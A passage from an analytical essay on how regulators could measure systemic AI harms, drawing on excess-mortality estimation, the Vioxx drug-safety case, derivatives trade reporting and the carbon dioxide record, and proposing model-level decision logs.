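But a panel can hide the weighting problem rather than solve it. An official deciding whether to act still weighs the indicators against each other, but without writing the weights down. Companies and politicians can each quote whichever indicator suits them. If an index's weights are disputed, critics can at least see them and recalculate the result.

Panels also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 independent indicators gives a false alarm in 5% of months, there will be at least one false alarm in 64% of months (1 − 0.95^20). Requiring at least three alarms in the same month reduces this to about 8%, but a fault that affects only one indicator would then trigger no response. The 8% also assumes that the indicators are independent, which they are not. Rapid growth in AI use could raise concentration, usage and incident counts together without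 making any model less reliable.

Another objection is the reporting burden. Authorities that answered the FSB's questions recommended limiting surveys to a few valuable questions, and one attributed its very high response rate to the simplicity of its survey. So five indicators that most firms report properly may be more useful than twenty that few firms do.

A small panel of indicators seems better than an index for now, mainly because nobody can justify the weights an index would need. The panel would work best if its indicators came from different sources, such as secret tests, usage data and complaints, and if authorities decided in advance what they must do when each indicator raises an alarm. Otherwise they would have to decide during an emergency, with several indicators conflicting.

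## Have other fields built meters for harms that had none?

Even a good panel of indicators would not give AI a single shared measure like grid frequency. One reply is that the obstacle is institutional, not inherent in the harm, because nobody has yet made the right people hand over the right records. Epidemics, drug side effects and banks' hidden exposures had no meter at first either, and governments eventually built something for each. But even a good meter can leave a lot out, as the one for carbon dioxide has for decades.

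### Counting deaths without knowing the cause

Official counts of deaths from an epidemic miss people who died without a test. They also miss people who died of something else because they couldn't get treatment. *Excess mortality* includes both groups, as *The mortality burden related to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021* explains, because it ignores causes of death altogether:

excess deaths = deaths observed − deaths expected

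The expected number is an estimate of how many people would have died anyway, usually based on deaths in the years just before. England began to register deaths nationally in 1837, and by the late 1840s the statistician William Farr was applying this method to the registers to estimate how many Londoners an influenza epidemic had killed.

The hard part of measuring excess deaths is estimating the expected number. The review *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* compares several estimates. Xiao's team subtracted 1.30 million expected deaths from 3.17 million actual deaths and got an excess of 1.87 million. Jha's team subtracted 1.35 million from 2.70 million and got 1.35 million. Huang's team put actual deaths at 2.9 million, more than Jha's, but expected 2.2 million, so its excess was only 0.7 million.

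Estimates of excess deaths can be disputed even where death registers are good. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 194,988 excess deaths in Germany for 2020 and 2021. Revisions lowered this to 122,000 and later to 101,505, according to *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration*, a paper sceptical of high death tolls. Analysts traced the first figure to the flexible curve, or spline, that the WHO had used to predict normal mortality. Ferenci (2023) studied this problem with simulated death records in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*. About 2 million people died in Germany in those two years, so raising the expected number of deaths by about 5% cut the excess almost in half.

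*Beyond death counts* notes that there is no gold standard for this prediction. A short reference period reflects recent trends but also picks up more random variation, according to *Covid-19 related excess mortality*. The observed number is also uncertain where registers have gaps. The WHO had data from only 17 of India's 36 states and territories, and estimated 4.74 million excess deaths for the country, with a 95% interval from 3.31 to 6.45 million (*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*).

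Excess mortality can also miss a harm that grows slowly. Suppose a new hazard kills 1,000 people in its first year, 2,000 in its second, and 1,000 more each year after that. An analyst who fits a straight line to the first five years will predict the 6,000 deaths of the sixth year and report no excess. To avoid this, the analyst has to use a baseline from before the hazard existed, as the studies of excess vocabulary do by using text from before ChatGPT.

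### A side effect that looked like ordinary illness

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, and it raised their risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Regulators relied mainly on voluntary reports from doctors and patients to discover a drug's side effects after approval. These reports work best for conditions that are otherwise very rare. But when a 74-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor has little reason to suspect the painkiller. More than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, by one estimate given in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). The reports also don't show how many people took the drug and stayed well, so nobody can calculate the rate of side effects from them.

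An early warning came from a clinical trial whose results reached the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000. In the trial, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller (*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). The trial had no placebo group, and the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002, but Merck withdrew the drug only in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo had also shown the risk.

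That trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. At that rate, the drug's 80 million users would have had about 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, which Moslemzadeh and colleagues present as a possibility. This figure is probably too high, because many people must have taken the drug for less time than the trial's participants did.

A harm of this size may show up in hospital statistics. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that inpatient stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on sale, and closely followed national prescription rates for rofecoxib and a similar drug (a correlation of 0.93). Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia showed no such pattern. This is weak evidence about the drug, because it compares two hospitals with national prescription rates over five years, when many other things could also have changed.

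Records of individual patients are far more useful. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practitioners' records to study people who had taken rofecoxib and later had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. In the three months before the event, 42% of them had used the drug. In earlier three-month periods, they had used it only 29% of the time. Comparing patients with themselves at earlier times removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as their sex or genes. This method gave an estimated 83% increase in risk, and the team would have seen a significant increase with the first two years of data, about three years before Merck withdrew the drug. Comparing different patients gave an estimated increase of 18% and would have needed three years of data to show a significant increase.

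I'd be cautious about the two-year figure.

The method overstates a drug's risk while prescriptions are rising, as they usually do after a launch. The estimate after two years was almost a fourfold risk, far above the later estimate of 83%. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also knew which drug and which illness to look at. A regulator in 2001 would have had to search through many drugs and possible side effects, and some of the signals would have been false alarms.

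In September 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system for such searches. The FDA had to gain access to data on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. It reached the second target in 2011, and the Sentinel System became part of its regular work in 2016, twelve years after the withdrawal of Vioxx (Sentinel Initiative). The organisations that hold the data convert them to a common format and answer the FDA's queries themselves, which helps protect patients' privacy.

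Sentinel's analysis system was unsuitable for 197 (60%) of the 330 safety concerns that the FDA raised between 2016 and 2021, according to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). A major reason was a lack of clinical detail. An insurance claim may show that a patient had a scan, for example, but not what the doctor saw on it. Sentinel has since linked claims to detailed health records for more than 20 million people.

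### Who owes what to whom

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators did not know who had used derivatives to sell insurance against its default, or how much they had sold. According to *Shedding light on dark markets* (Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues, 2016), the official American inquiry concluded that the Federal Reserve "did not have the information needed to act".

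The information was in the books of thousands of separate firms. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms must report these contracts to central databases called *trade repositories*. The EU passed its law in 2012, and reporting began in February 2014. Abad and colleagues published the first analysis of the EU-wide data in September 2016, eight years after Lehman's failure. By the end of 2015, six repositories had received 27 billion records. Combining the repositories' data was so difficult that the team used only data from the largest one.

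The data showed who would gain or lose from a given event, which market prices don't reveal. Banks' interest-rate contracts, for example, gained value when rates rose, while those of insurers and pension funds lost value. The data therefore measured exposure before anything had gone wrong.

The collapse of Archegos, a firm that managed an American family's fortune, was a harder test. Archegos used contracts with several banks to bet on a few shares, and each bank saw only its own contracts. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost more than $10 billion. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, found that the firm's contracts with banks in the EU and its close neighbours grew by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March. Five shares made up 80% of its bets on rising prices.

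ESMA published this fourteen months after the collapse. Its data were also incomplete, because British banks had stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020 and American rules on reporting such contracts took effect only in November 2021. The banks could not have used the data to protect themselves either, because only supervisors had access to reports on individual firms, as Risk.net's *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* points out.

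The records also contain errors. Both parties to a contract usually report it, so their reports should match. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), the main checks for mismatches flagged between about 30% and 55% of records in mid-2024, shortly after a change in the reporting rules, and 10% to 12% by the end of 2025. About 10% of the roughly 35 million open records also lacked a valuation, which left about 3.5 million contracts or positions without one almost twelve years after reporting began.

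### An excellent meter of the wrong thing

Before 1958, scientists had only scattered measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, and many assumed that the oceans absorbed nearly all of what people emitted. That year Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and within a few years he had shown that the concentration was rising. It has since risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 425.

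Carbon dioxide emissions add up, whoever emits them. Every 7.8 billion tonnes that stay in the air raise the concentration by one part per million. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, and the oceans and plants absorb roughly half, so the concentration should rise by 40 × 0.5 / 7.8, or about 2.6 parts per million a year, which is close to the measured rise.

The harm from carbon dioxide comes through heat, floods and rising seas, often decades later, because oceans warm and ice sheets melt slowly. The UN's climate panel first concluded that the evidence suggested a human influence on the climate in 1995, 37 years after Keeling's first carbon dioxide reading. A coastal town can't work out how high to build its sea wall from the concentration alone, however accurately it is measured. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed on limits in degrees of warming.

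AI companies could build a similar meter by publishing how many answers their models give each day. The counts could be added together across companies, but the total would be the same whether the models' mistakes were spread across different people or all fell on the same people.

### What a constructed meter needs

These cases suggest four conditions. Analysts need an outcome they can count, such as a death. They need a *denominator*, the number of people or decisions exposed to the risk, which voluntary drug reports lack. They need a baseline for comparison. And they need access to records that does not depend on goodwill, usually because a law compels it. The three main kinds of AI harm meet these conditions to very different degrees:

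| Condition | Wrongful decisions | Market losses | Shared mistaken beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countable outcome | Often, though some errors never come to light | Yes, in money | Only through surveys |
| Known denominator | Yes, within each organisation | Yes, from trade reports | No |
| Baseline | Earlier decisions, or those of other models | Disputed, since nobody knows the true price | Weak, since AI text now reaches almost everyone |
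| Compulsory access | Partial | Yes for trades, but not for the models behind them | No, and it would invade people's privacy |

The reply about institutions is therefore most convincing for wrongful decisions. A missed cancer usually appears in a patient's records eventually, so analysts could study diagnostic models much as they studied rofecoxib. Hiring is harder to study because an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

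The main thing analysts lack is a record of which model made which decision, and when. Suppose a country has 20,000 melanomas a year and AI models miss 10% of them. An update to one model, which reads a tenth of the cases, then raises its miss rate to 15%. If the records don't name the model, analysts see only the national rate, which rises from 10% to 10.5%. With the same standards as in the earlier calculation (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), they need about 28,600 melanomas to detect this rise, which takes 17 months. If the records name the model and its version, they need only about 320 melanomas from that model, which takes two months. In both cases, the analysts must also wait until doctors discover the missed cancers.

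A useful record would identify the model's configuration as well as its name, because in Anthropic's faults of 2025 the quality of an answer depended on which server handled the request. To find people whom every system fails, analysts would have to link each person's records across organisations. If all models had the same flaw from the start, comparing them would not reveal it, and analysts would need records of outcomes from before the models came into use. Those records are easier to preserve now than to reconstruct later.

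Markets need a smaller change. EU firms must already state in their transaction reports which algorithm made an investment decision. But each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms that use the same language model will report different ones. A common code for each model would let supervisors test whether firms with the same model trade alike, although they still wouldn't know whether the trades were mistaken. This is an awkward time to add one, because ESMA is trying to simplify reporting. In 2025 it asked firms how they could report data only once, and decided not to propose changes to transaction reports while that review continues.

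Records of model use would help least with measuring what people believe. A developer's logs can show that a million people received the same wrong answer, but not how many believed it. Finding that out would still take the long-running surveys described earlier.

Some recent rules require organisations to keep relevant records. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers. The register can show who supplies a bank, but not which model made a given decision. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log their operation automatically once its postponed rules apply.

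Under the AI Act, providers and users of these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That is short for this purpose. Even with good records, detecting the risk from rofecoxib would have taken about two years. Longer storage increases the danger to privacy, but Sentinel offers a way to limit it. Hospitals, employers and AI developers could keep their own records in a common format and answer the same queries from a regulator, who would receive only the totals. Counting systemic failures would require linking one person's records across organisations, which would be harder under this arrangement.
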